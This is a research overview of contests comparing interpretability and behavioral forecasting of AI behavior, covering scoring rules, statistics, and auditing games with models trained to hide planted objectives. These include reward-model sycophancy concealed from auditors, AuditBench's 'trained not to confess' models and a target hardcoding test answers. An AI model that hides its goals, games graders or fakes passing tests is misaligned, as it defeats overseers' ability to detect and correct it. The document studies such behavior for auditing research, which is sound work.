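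According to jamesrahenry, two entries at the top of the public leaderboard, with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, disappeared in a rescoring after Phase 1 closed, while almost every other score stayed the same. The first was about 6,800 times better than plain sampling, whereas Team Puffi's sampling entry was about seven times better. Participants had already argued that no published technique could explain such results. The organizers do not appear to have published a reason for the removals, so it is unclear whether the entries exploited the counter, contained the answers in some form, or broke another rule.

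It is hard to tell which kind of method won, even from the legitimate part of the leaderboard, because only prizewinners have to release their code. One contestant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. ARC partly made up for this by offering separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. ARC wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or careful performance optimization. A contest designed to compare two kinds of method should require contestants to describe the method behind every entry before it is scored.

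Testing on new networks of the same shape protects against tuning to particular networks, but not against tuning to the shape. 504aldo's estimator contains a table of 16 numbers, one for each layer, fitted to eight public networks. Random networks of the same shape are so statistically similar that these numbers work on all of them. The contest had no held-out shift, because every test network had a shape that entrants had already seen.

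### From random networks to trained ones

The contest results don't show which approach would win on a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) method starts by treating activations as normally distributed, then corrects for the simplest departures from normality. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important. In Hilton's example, a model misbehaves only when three particular neurons fire together, and an estimator that tracks how pairs of neurons vary together could miss the combination. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need some kind of advice about which departures to track, updated at each training step, but has not yet built this.

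The constants that 504aldo fitted to eight networks would not help either. Two random networks of the same shape are drawn from the same distribution, but a language model trained to write code and one trained to refuse dangerous requests may differ in ways that nobody can summarize in 16 numbers.

The question was also unusually favorable to sampling, because every run contributes to the estimate of an average output. ARC reports that its method has a larger advantage on rare events than on averages. But the contest favored analysis by specifying the input distribution exactly, which nobody can do for the prompts that users will send to a chatbot.

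The design carries over to trained models much better than the results do. A contest on trained models could use the same single budget, measured in ordinary runs of the target model, and the same final test on fresh cases. Establishing the correct answers would take much more compute. Organizers can run a small random network a billion times, but collecting a billion responses from a large language model isn't practical, so they would need to use smaller models or accept noisier answers.

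### Reporting a curve instead of a point

The method that wins at one compute budget may lose at another, as 504aldo's results show. The table compares analytic estimators on the Phase 2 networks with pure sampling using the same amount of compute. The sampling figures are scaled from 504aldo's value of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at the full budget, using the rule that squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

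| Share of the budget | Analytic estimator | Squared error, analysis (× 10⁻⁸) | Squared error, sampling (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | ARC's covariance method | 393 | 5,100 |
| 25% | 504aldo, final version | 2.13 | 475 |
| 51% | 504aldo, earlier version | 2.08 | 236 |

The advantage of analysis over sampling grows from a factor of 13 at the smallest budget to more than 220 at a quarter of the full budget, then falls to about 110 at half. Doubling the compute from a quarter to half made the analytic estimator almost no more accurate, because its remaining error came from the approximations. Sampling doesn't have this limit, so it would match the estimator at nearly 60 times the contest's budget and be more accurate beyond that.

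On a log-log graph of squared error against budget, sampling's error is a straight line that falls by a factor of ten for every tenfold increase in budget. An analytic method's error may start far below that line and then flatten out. The point where the two cross is more informative than either side's score at one budget. ARC drew such a graph for its original method, which beat sampling over seven orders of magnitude of computation on networks with four hidden layers.

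The contest's score hides part of this curve. ARC's covariance method used 2.4% of the compute budget, but the rules counted it as using 10%, which made its score more than four times worse than its accuracy per operation would justify. The rule is reasonable for choosing a prizewinner, because without some minimum a program that did almost nothing could win. A curve doesn't need this rule, because readers can see both compute and accuracy.

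Accuracy can also be expressed as the number of ordinary runs needed to achieve it. By that measure, 504aldo's final version is as accurate as about 3.7 million runs and uses as much compute as about 16,600. This measure would make sense for trained models too, at least for questions about rates. If an interpretability tool estimates how often a model will refuse a class of requests as accurately as 50 trial runs would, but uses as much compute as 2,000, it is only worth using where people can't run the trials.

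For forecasts of single outcomes, organizers could set budgets equal to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs of the target model on practice inputs, and have each arm submit separate forecasts at each budget. The Stanford competition similarly asks for repeated forecasts as entrants observe more results. Each arm should choose its method for each budget in advance, because picking the best of several versions afterward would make its results look better than anyone could have achieved. Some interpretability tools will have no forecasts at the smaller budgets, because building them takes more compute than 1,000 runs. Organizers could plot results for those tools twice, once counting the compute used to build them and once leaving it out for developers who already own the tool.

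## Scoring the forecasts and telling a real difference from noise

Even when both arms have equal budgets, a badly designed score can make the wrong method win. Suppose a target model refuses a request 70% of the time, and a forecaster has worked this out. The organizers want the forecaster to report 70%, without rounding up to 100% or hedging at 50%. A *proper scoring rule* rewards this, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

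### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let *Y* be 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't, *p* the probability the forecaster believes, and *q* the probability they report. The *Brier score* is the squared error (*q* − *Y*)², so lower is better. The forecaster expects it to be

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

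The *logarithmic score* is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

and the slope of *L* is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)). The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so *L* is lowest at *q* = *p* and this score is strictly proper too. If *p* is the true probability, the amount by which *L*(*q*) exceeds its minimum is the KL divergence, which Mills and colleagues used in *ALMANACS*.

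In the refusal example, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 and a forecast of certain refusal scores 0.30, so false certainty is worse than a 50% forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.61 for the 0.7 forecast and infinite for certainty, because the model will sometimes comply. Accuracy is 70% for both 0.7 and certainty, since both count as predicting a refusal.

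### Rare and serious behavior

The two scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen with proper scores even when data is unlimited. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in 1,000 runs, and one forecaster puts the chance at one in a million while another puts it at one in 200.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Implied sabotages in a million runs |
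|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the true rate) | 0.000999 | 0.0079 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001000 | 0.0138 | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.001015 | 0.0103 | 5,000 |

If the true rate of sabotage is one in 1,000, a forecast of one in a million ranks higher under the Brier score than a forecast of one in 200, because it is closer in absolute terms. The logarithmic score reverses the ranking, since one in 200 is wrong by a factor of 5 and one in a million by a factor of 1,000. A developer would probably prefer the logarithmic ranking, because planning for one sabotage and getting 1,000 is more dangerous than overestimating the number fivefold.

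*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites the criticism that the logarithmic score has no upper limit and reacts strongly to small changes in a forecast. If a behavior occurs after a forecast of one in a million, that single case adds a penalty of 13.8, compared with at most 1 under the Brier score, and could decide a contest of several hundred forecasts. Organizers can cap forecasts, say at 1% and 99%, but that cap would make all three forecasts in the table identical, so the lower limit has to be below the lowest rate they care about.

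Neither score helps much if the behavior never appears. In 1,000 runs of this model, there is a 37% chance of no sabotage, in which case the forecaster who said one in a million does better on both scores. Organizers can reduce this problem by choosing inputs on which the behavior is more common, or by running the model many more times and scoring forecasts of the rate. The preregistration should name one of the two scores as the main one.

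### What accuracy and AUC miss

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls accuracy proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of a threshold a forecast falls. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore get the same credit. For the model that sabotages one run in 1,000, a forecaster who always predicts no sabotage is 99.9% accurate.

AUC, the main measure in CHIVE, depends only on the order of the forecasts. A forecaster who divides every probability by ten keeps the same AUC, even if the behavior occurs in most of the cases they put at 9%. AUC is still useful for detecting whether a method provides any information, because organizers can correct a consistent bias later. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely the behavior is, which they can't learn from a ranking.

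### Calibration, resolution and skill

A Brier score mixes several kinds of success and failure, and organizers can separate them. Sort the *N* forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ forecasts of *f*ₖ, let *o*ₖ be the share of its cases in which the behavior occurred, and let *ō* be the share over all cases. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

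The first term is the *calibration* error, which is zero if behavior given a 30% chance occurs 30% of the time. The second is *resolution*, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last is *uncertainty*, which depends only on how common the behavior is. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes that every strictly proper score can be split this way.

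Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 50 cases, of which 40 occur, and 30% to another 50, of which 10 occur. The calibration error is 0.01, the resolution 0.09 and the uncertainty 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would have scored 0.16. The forecaster could have learned this correction from practice cases, though it may not hold if the distribution of cases shifts. Resolution is harder to improve because that takes new information about individual cases. Someone who always reports the overall rate has perfect calibration but no resolution.

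The *skill score* compares a forecast with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the baseline).

The forecaster above has a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32 relative to someone who always says 50%, and −0.06 relative to a behavioral arm that scores 0.16. Raw Brier scores from different test sets are not comparable because they depend on how often the behavior occurs. If it occurs in 10% of cases, anyone who always says 10% scores 0.09.

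### Brier scoring in Stanford's competition

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition applies the Brier score to the six rounds of forecasts that each program makes as it sees more graded answers. For each combination of an AI system and a benchmark, Stanford AIMS Lab randomly splits the questions in half, reveals answers only from one half and scores the program on the other. If *B*ₙ is the Brier score after *n* answers, the combined score is

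0.1*B*₀ + 0.2*B*₁ + 0.2*B*₃ + 0.2*B*₇ + 0.2*B*₁₅ + 0.1*B*₃₁.

This is the area under the learning curve on a scale of log₂(*n* + 1), which spaces the six budgets equally. Half the weight falls on forecasts made after three answers or fewer. The organizers also report calibration error, but only as a diagnostic, because it is sensitive to sample size.

No final ranking appears to be public as of 5 December 2026, but two teams have published results from runs on the hidden data. The simpler program is by Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. It starts from the system's average success rate on public benchmarks, *m*, or from an overall average for systems with too little data. After seeing *n* answers, *s* of them correct, it predicts

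(2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*)

for every remaining question. With *m* = 0.6 and six of seven answers correct, the forecast is 80%. The program scored 0.188, which is 24.6% below the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. On public data, starting from each system's record gave 0.2003 and starting every system at 50% gave 0.1996, so the skill came from counting the revealed answers.

Before a system's first answer, there are no results to count. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate each system's accuracy at that point from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. Over five trial runs covering 39 combinations of system and hidden benchmark, these estimates had an average Brier score of 0.199 (90% interval 0.166 to 0.227), about 20% better than always forecasting 50%.

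Most of that knowledge depended on the system's identity. On 71 public cases, the estimates had a typical error of 0.141 with the identity and 0.211 without it, compared with 0.217 for a constant guess of 50%. Contest organizers should therefore give the target model's name to both the interpretability and behavioral arms or to neither. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. Separate results for each target model, like those planned for the AIMO challenge, would show how much of an arm's score comes from knowledge about the systems.

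Stanford AIMS Lab gives every combination of system and benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many responses it has. The choice of weighting can reverse a result. Shan and colleagues tested how well GPT-4.1 ordered pairs of systems released after its training data ended. Its accuracy was 3 percentage points higher than that of ordering by release date when every pair had equal weight, but 4 points lower when every benchmark did.

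### Whether internals add information

A skill score can show that the interpretability arm lost to the behavioral arm, but the losing method may still improve the winner's forecast, as sampling did in the blended entry to ARC's contest. Suppose a model's behavior depends on two signals, one visible in the transcript and the other visible only in the model's activations, and all four combinations of these signals are equally common.

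| Transcript signal | Internal signal | Chance of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90% |
| Present | Absent | 70% |
| Absent | Present | 30% |
| Absent | Absent | 10% |

Someone who sees only the transcript would forecast 80% or 20%, for an expected Brier score of 0.16. Someone who sees only the internal signal would forecast 60% or 40% and score 0.24, barely better than guessing. Someone who sees both would score 0.15. The internal signal alone gives a much worse forecast than the transcript alone, but adding it to the transcript improves the score by about 6%.

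*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of comparison for probes. The method trains one probe on a baseline, such as a word's identity, and another on the baseline plus the model's activations, then subtracts the first result from the second. In the language model RoBERTa, a separate comparison had suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that these layers lost only the part-of-speech information that was already available from the word itself.

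In a prediction contest, the organizers can combine the two arms' forecasts by a formula. Let *b* be the behavioral forecast and *i* the interpretability forecast. On practice cases, the organizers fit

ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) + *γ* ln(*i* / (1 − *i*)),

where *c* is the combined forecast. They also fit a version without the last term, then freeze both and compare their Brier scores on the test. The version without *i* is necessary because fitting corrects the behavioral arm's calibration, and the interpretability method should get no credit for that. CHIVE's tool arms also had both kinds of evidence, but there the forecaster had to combine them by judgment. A formula removes some of that dependence on the forecaster's skill, although weights fitted on practice cases may be wrong after a shift.

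A second source of predictions seems to add more when the first is weak. Shan and colleagues predicted systems' accuracy from their results on other benchmarks, then added Claude's estimates, which removed 42% of the remaining squared error (90% interval 29% to 52%). The baseline explained only 22% of the differences between systems. With a fuller table of scores, the baseline explained 39%, and Claude's estimates removed 32% of the remaining squared error, though this comparison used somewhat fewer cases. An interpretability tool will likewise seem to add more if it is tested against a weak behavioral forecaster.

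A tool's score can also fall after a shift because the new cases contain less information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with a floor, the score simple inputs already give, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity needed to weight the studies correctly. After a shift, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe still recovered about 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Garg also computed floors from the input text for four influential claims about what language models represent. Some held up, while the text alone largely explained others.

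The behavioral baseline is the floor in a contest, so organizers need to score it again on the shifted cases. The ceiling is harder to find, but organizers can at least run the target model many times on each input to estimate the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the part of the Brier score that comes from the model's own randomness and that no forecaster can remove.

### How many forecasts a contest really has

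A contest with 20 target models and 30 prompts per model produces 600 forecasts, but they provide much less evidence than 600 independent ones, because a forecaster who misunderstands a model will probably be wrong about it on many prompts.

Let there be *k* models with *m* forecasts each. Suppose each forecast's score has variance *σ*², and any two scores for the same model have correlation *ρ*. The sum of one model's scores has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so its variance is

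*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If the models are independent, the average over all *km* forecasts has variance

(*σ*² / *km*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

Independent forecasts would give a variance of *σ*²/*km*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, so the contest is only as precise as one with *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent forecasts. With 20 models, 30 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 600/15.5, or about 39. The table shows the effect of spreading the same 600 forecasts over more models.

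| Design | Worth at correlation 0.5 | Worth at correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, 30 prompts each | 39 | 154 |
| 40 models, 15 prompts each | 75 | 250 |
| 100 models, 6 prompts each | 171 | 400 |

Adding prompts soon helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, the number of models divided by the correlation. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 40, and even 300 prompts per model would be equivalent to just under 40 independent forecasts.

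Correlations this large occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for shared passages gave 1.34. If every passage had the same number of questions, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.54 between answers on the same passage.

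The right grouping depends on what the organizers want to conclude. If they want to know whether a tool will help with models nobody has tested, each model counts as one observation. A contest on a single target model can treat prompts as the observations, but its result applies only to that model.

### Comparing the arms on the same cases

Some cases are hard for everyone, and comparing the arms case by case removes much of that noise. If *A* and *B* are the average scores of the two arms, then

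Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

Suppose each arm's average score has a standard error of 0.02 and the two averages have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible if both arms read the same transcripts. The standard error of the difference is then 0.009. If the organizers ignored the pairing, they would get 0.028, and an uplift of 0.02 would look like noise.

Shan and colleagues' trial runs show how misleading unpaired results can be. The combined score averaged 0.162 in three runs without Claude's estimates and a worse 0.177 in five runs with them. But each run drew different systems, and the later runs also did worse after 31 answers, when Claude's estimate hardly matters, which suggests that their cases were harder. In simulations that gave both versions the same cases, the estimates improved the score from 0.2012 to 0.1941, with a standard error of 0.0009 for the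 difference. The team had used those benchmarks during development, so the gain may be too optimistic, but differences in case difficulty don't distort it.

For yes-or-no forecasts, *McNemar's test* compares the two arms on the same cases. It ignores cases that both arms got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Suppose one arm gets 168 of 240 cases right and the other gets 156. If they differ on only 20 cases, the split is 16 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If they differ on 60 cases, the split is 36 to 24, and the chance is about 15%. Štefánik and colleagues plan to use this test in the AIMO challenge, where accuracy is the main metric.

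McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so it will be overconfident if there are many forecasts about each model. Organizers can instead *resample by model*:

1. Draw 20 models at random from the 20 in the contest, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every forecast about each drawn model, from both arms.
3. Calculate the difference between the arms' scores.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

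*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) applies this method to forecasts of which brands chatbots would mention. Its intervals come from 2,000 resamples of nine families of questions, with all translations and repeats of a question kept together. With so few families, the method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If all 20 models get the same 30 prompts, forecasts about the same prompt will also be correlated, so the organizers should resample the prompts too.

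### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sides were equal. By a normal approximation, these figures imply a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side of the estimate, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for either team and don't show that the two are equal.

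To support a claim that two arms predict equally well, organizers have to state in advance what difference would be too small to matter. The arms are practically equal if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Shan and colleagues tested Claude's estimates on eight benchmarks they had never used in development. The combined score changed by −0.0011, with a 90% interval from −0.009 to +0.007. This would count as practical equality with a margin of 0.01 but would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.005. The interval even includes the 0.0071 improvement found in the earlier simulations.

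Organizers can work out before the contest whether it is large enough. Suppose an uplift of 0.01 in Brier score would matter, and the difference between the arms has a standard deviation of 0.1 from case to case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that uplift at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 / 0.01)² = 784

independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.5 and 30 prompts per model, this would take about 405 models. The relevant correlation is between the paired differences, though, and it may be much lower, because a model that is hard to predict lowers both arms' scores together. At 0.05, about 64 models would be enough. Organizers should estimate this correlation on practice models first. If it did turn out to be 0.5, a contest with 20 models would have a 95% interval of about 0.03 on either side of its estimate, so it would probably miss an uplift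 of 0.01 and could not rule one out.

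## Blinded auditing games with planted objectives

A contest needs many target models, and organizers can make more by training a goal or quirk (a *planted objective*) into existing ones. In an auditing game, the organizers know this objective and the auditors have to find it. The organizers can therefore score the auditors' reports against it, and the auditors can't fit their findings to an answer they haven't seen. If the auditors are AI agents, the organizers can also restart the game from the same point as often as they like.

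### A model that tries to please its graders

Chatbots learn partly from a *reward model*, a second network trained to imitate people's ratings of answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game based on 52 invented mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up blog posts, academic papers and similar documents that described the mistakes as real, then reinforced the model for exploiting 47 of the 52.

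The other five tested what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to exploit the remaining five mistakes, but it did so without ever being reinforced for it. The only link between all these behaviors is the information that reward models rate them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to get high ratings from reward models. At first the model readily revealed this objective, so the researchers also trained it never to give its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

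The team that trained the model worked behind a strict information barrier. Four other teams investigated it with different levels of access, and three of them could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the 52 behaviors. Each team had to explain that behavior's root cause and list all the model's other behaviors with the same cause.

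The auditors tried many approaches. They asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they began its reply with a fake hidden scratchpad, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. They also used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active when the model behaved oddly.

All three teams with training data won, and the team without it lost. The winners broke through when they found the small set of documents about reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until one led to the documents. Kocher, West and colleagues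 (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

### What a game with four teams can show

The 90-minute win is weaker evidence for interpretability than it seems, because Anthropic found that a simpler method, semantic search, worked equally well. Semantic search ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Starting from the same sentence, it found the same kind of documents, and it needs the training data but not the model.

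The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from the model's chocolate omelette recipe. Semantic search with that recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the chocolate to appear. Both methods started from the same text, so the comparison supports the narrow conclusion that an interpretability tool can link a behavior to training data that a text search would miss.

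Comparing the teams supports much less. If one of the four teams was bound to lose and access to data made no difference, the team without data had a one in four chance of losing. The teams may also have differed in skill, and a commenter on the post doubted that the losing team was as good as professional jailbreakers. The winners' dependence on the same documents is better evidence that the data mattered than the 3–1 result. To show that interpretability helped, the organizers would have needed several teams with the data but no access to internals, and several with both. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

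The documents also made the secret easier to extract with behavioral methods. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about reward models' mistakes in 2.4% of its outputs. One researcher called this an artifact of the training and expected a rate near zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training text.

### Replaying the game with AI auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports on AI agents that played it many times, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

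The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high. Agents sometimes struggle with things people wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so a tool may help an agent more or less than it would help a person. But agents can repeat an audit, so researchers can run the same auditor with and without a tool, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their natural-language autoencoder.

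### AuditBench

A game with one planted objective is only one test case, no matter how many times agents replay it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 target models, made by planting 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways each. The behaviors include flattering every user and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. A model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

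The researchers planted each behavior by training models on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of discreet answers, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalized revealing answers. Before this added training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work.

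The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behavior. Each target model was investigated 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success |
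|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes up to 100 openings, and the target continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message in up to 100 conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The helper writes up to 100 prompts, each with the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
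| The same three methods without a helper | The investigator writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The investigator reads summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |
| Four other interpretability tools | Confession steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words | about 39% on average |

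The last figure follows from the averages Sheshadri and colleagues give for each type of target. The three best tools are all behavioral, and their lead over ordinary chat comes from the helper that writes varied inputs.

Interpretability tools helped mainly on easier targets. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best behavioral tool, scaffolded text completion, also did much better on easier targets. It found the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model, which implies only about 31% on conversation-trained ones. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat by more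 than 2.1 points.

How readily a planted model describes its behavior seems to explain much of this. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how often a behavioral audit succeeded.

As a contest between behavioral and interpretability methods, AuditBench favored the behavioral side in one respect. The scaffolded behavioral tools accepted a hint from the investigator and ran up to 100 new inputs per call, while the autoencoder, oracle and logit-lens tools always returned the same material, taken from 50 generic prompts. An investigator who noticed something odd could not look at the activations behind it, although Anthropic's human auditors had been able to do so.

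The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and this overlap affects the main success for sparse autoencoders, which came from one of those 12, a model skeptical of AI regulation. The investigator found the skepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It found the same behavior in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

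The answer key covers only what the organizers meant to plant. A later check found that many KTO models continued past the end of their own answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled across the benchmark, nearly all from KTO models. A mistake in the training data had caused it. An auditor who accurately reported this behavior would have been marked wrong because it wasn't in the key. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models and reran every experiment, and the results above are the corrected ones.

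### When good evidence doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They showed a judge model a tool's output together with the true behavior, and asked whether the output was strong evidence for that behavior. Tools that did well on tests like this often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes.

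Investigators often underused a good tool. They never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted them. With Petri's summaries, investigators questioned the target about a third as often as they did without a tool, and in half of these runs they asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were usually irrelevant. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have, which led investigators to pursue false leads.

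The third cause is that recognizing evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. One target wrote code that passed impossible tests by hardcoding the expected results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are highly relevant if you already know the secret. The investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the hardcoding. They also misread behavioral evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

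A judge who is given the answer interprets the tool's output in hindsight. Such a test is useful for developing a tool with little effort, but a contest has to score what someone concludes from the tool without knowing the answer. *How to train your model organism* uses both kinds of test, and each interpretability result uses two of the auditor's 15 turns.

### Later results on the same models

Several newer methods compare a planted model with the model it started as, an approach known as *model diffing*. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts the original weights *W*₀ from the altered weights *W* and splits the difference into simple components, ordered by size:

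*W* − *W*₀ = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

It keeps only the first and largest component, adds it back to *W*₀, and asks the resulting model 15 questions that invite a confession. This should work if that component carries the planted behavior and the training against confessing lies mostly in the others. With ten guesses per model, the method succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with document-trained models, but only 18% to 38% with conversation-trained ones.

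AuditBench may suit this method unusually well, because it trained the behavior and the concealment as two separate adjustments and added them together. On an open copy of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model, which has 52 biases, keeping one component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three components revealed three biases. The investigator was also GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, which may explain part of the improvement over the earlier tools.

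The success of weight comparison doesn't show that internals were necessary. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests the same method against a behavioral one that amplifies differences between the two models' output probabilities, and the behavioral one performs equally well. Kocher and colleagues reached a similar result on other planted models. For each possible next token *v* after a text *x*, they compute

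Δ*ᵥ*(*x*) = ℓ*ᵥ*(*x*) − ℓ⁰*ᵥ*(*x*),

where ℓ and ℓ⁰ are the scores that the altered and original models give the token. They then list the tokens whose scores rise most often across ordinary web text. An auditing agent with this list did better than one with the results of a method that compares activations, including when the researchers had diluted the planted training with ordinary text. In these experiments, having the earlier version of the model seems to matter more than having its internals, so a contest should give that version to both arms or to neither.

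Another approach is to train a model to describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that made each copy describe its own planted behavior. An investigator with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts, versus 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier interpretability tool. Those figures probably come from the benchmark's first version.

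Comparisons of two models also allow a simple check for false alarms. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* includes pairs of identical models, for which any reported difference is an error.

### Picking the altered model from a pair

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a game in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025). A red team trained two models that performed almost equally well on ordinary inputs, but only one had an undesired behavior. A blue team had to pick that one, so guessing would be right half the time. The red team also supplied hints meant to imitate the clues that real users might notice.

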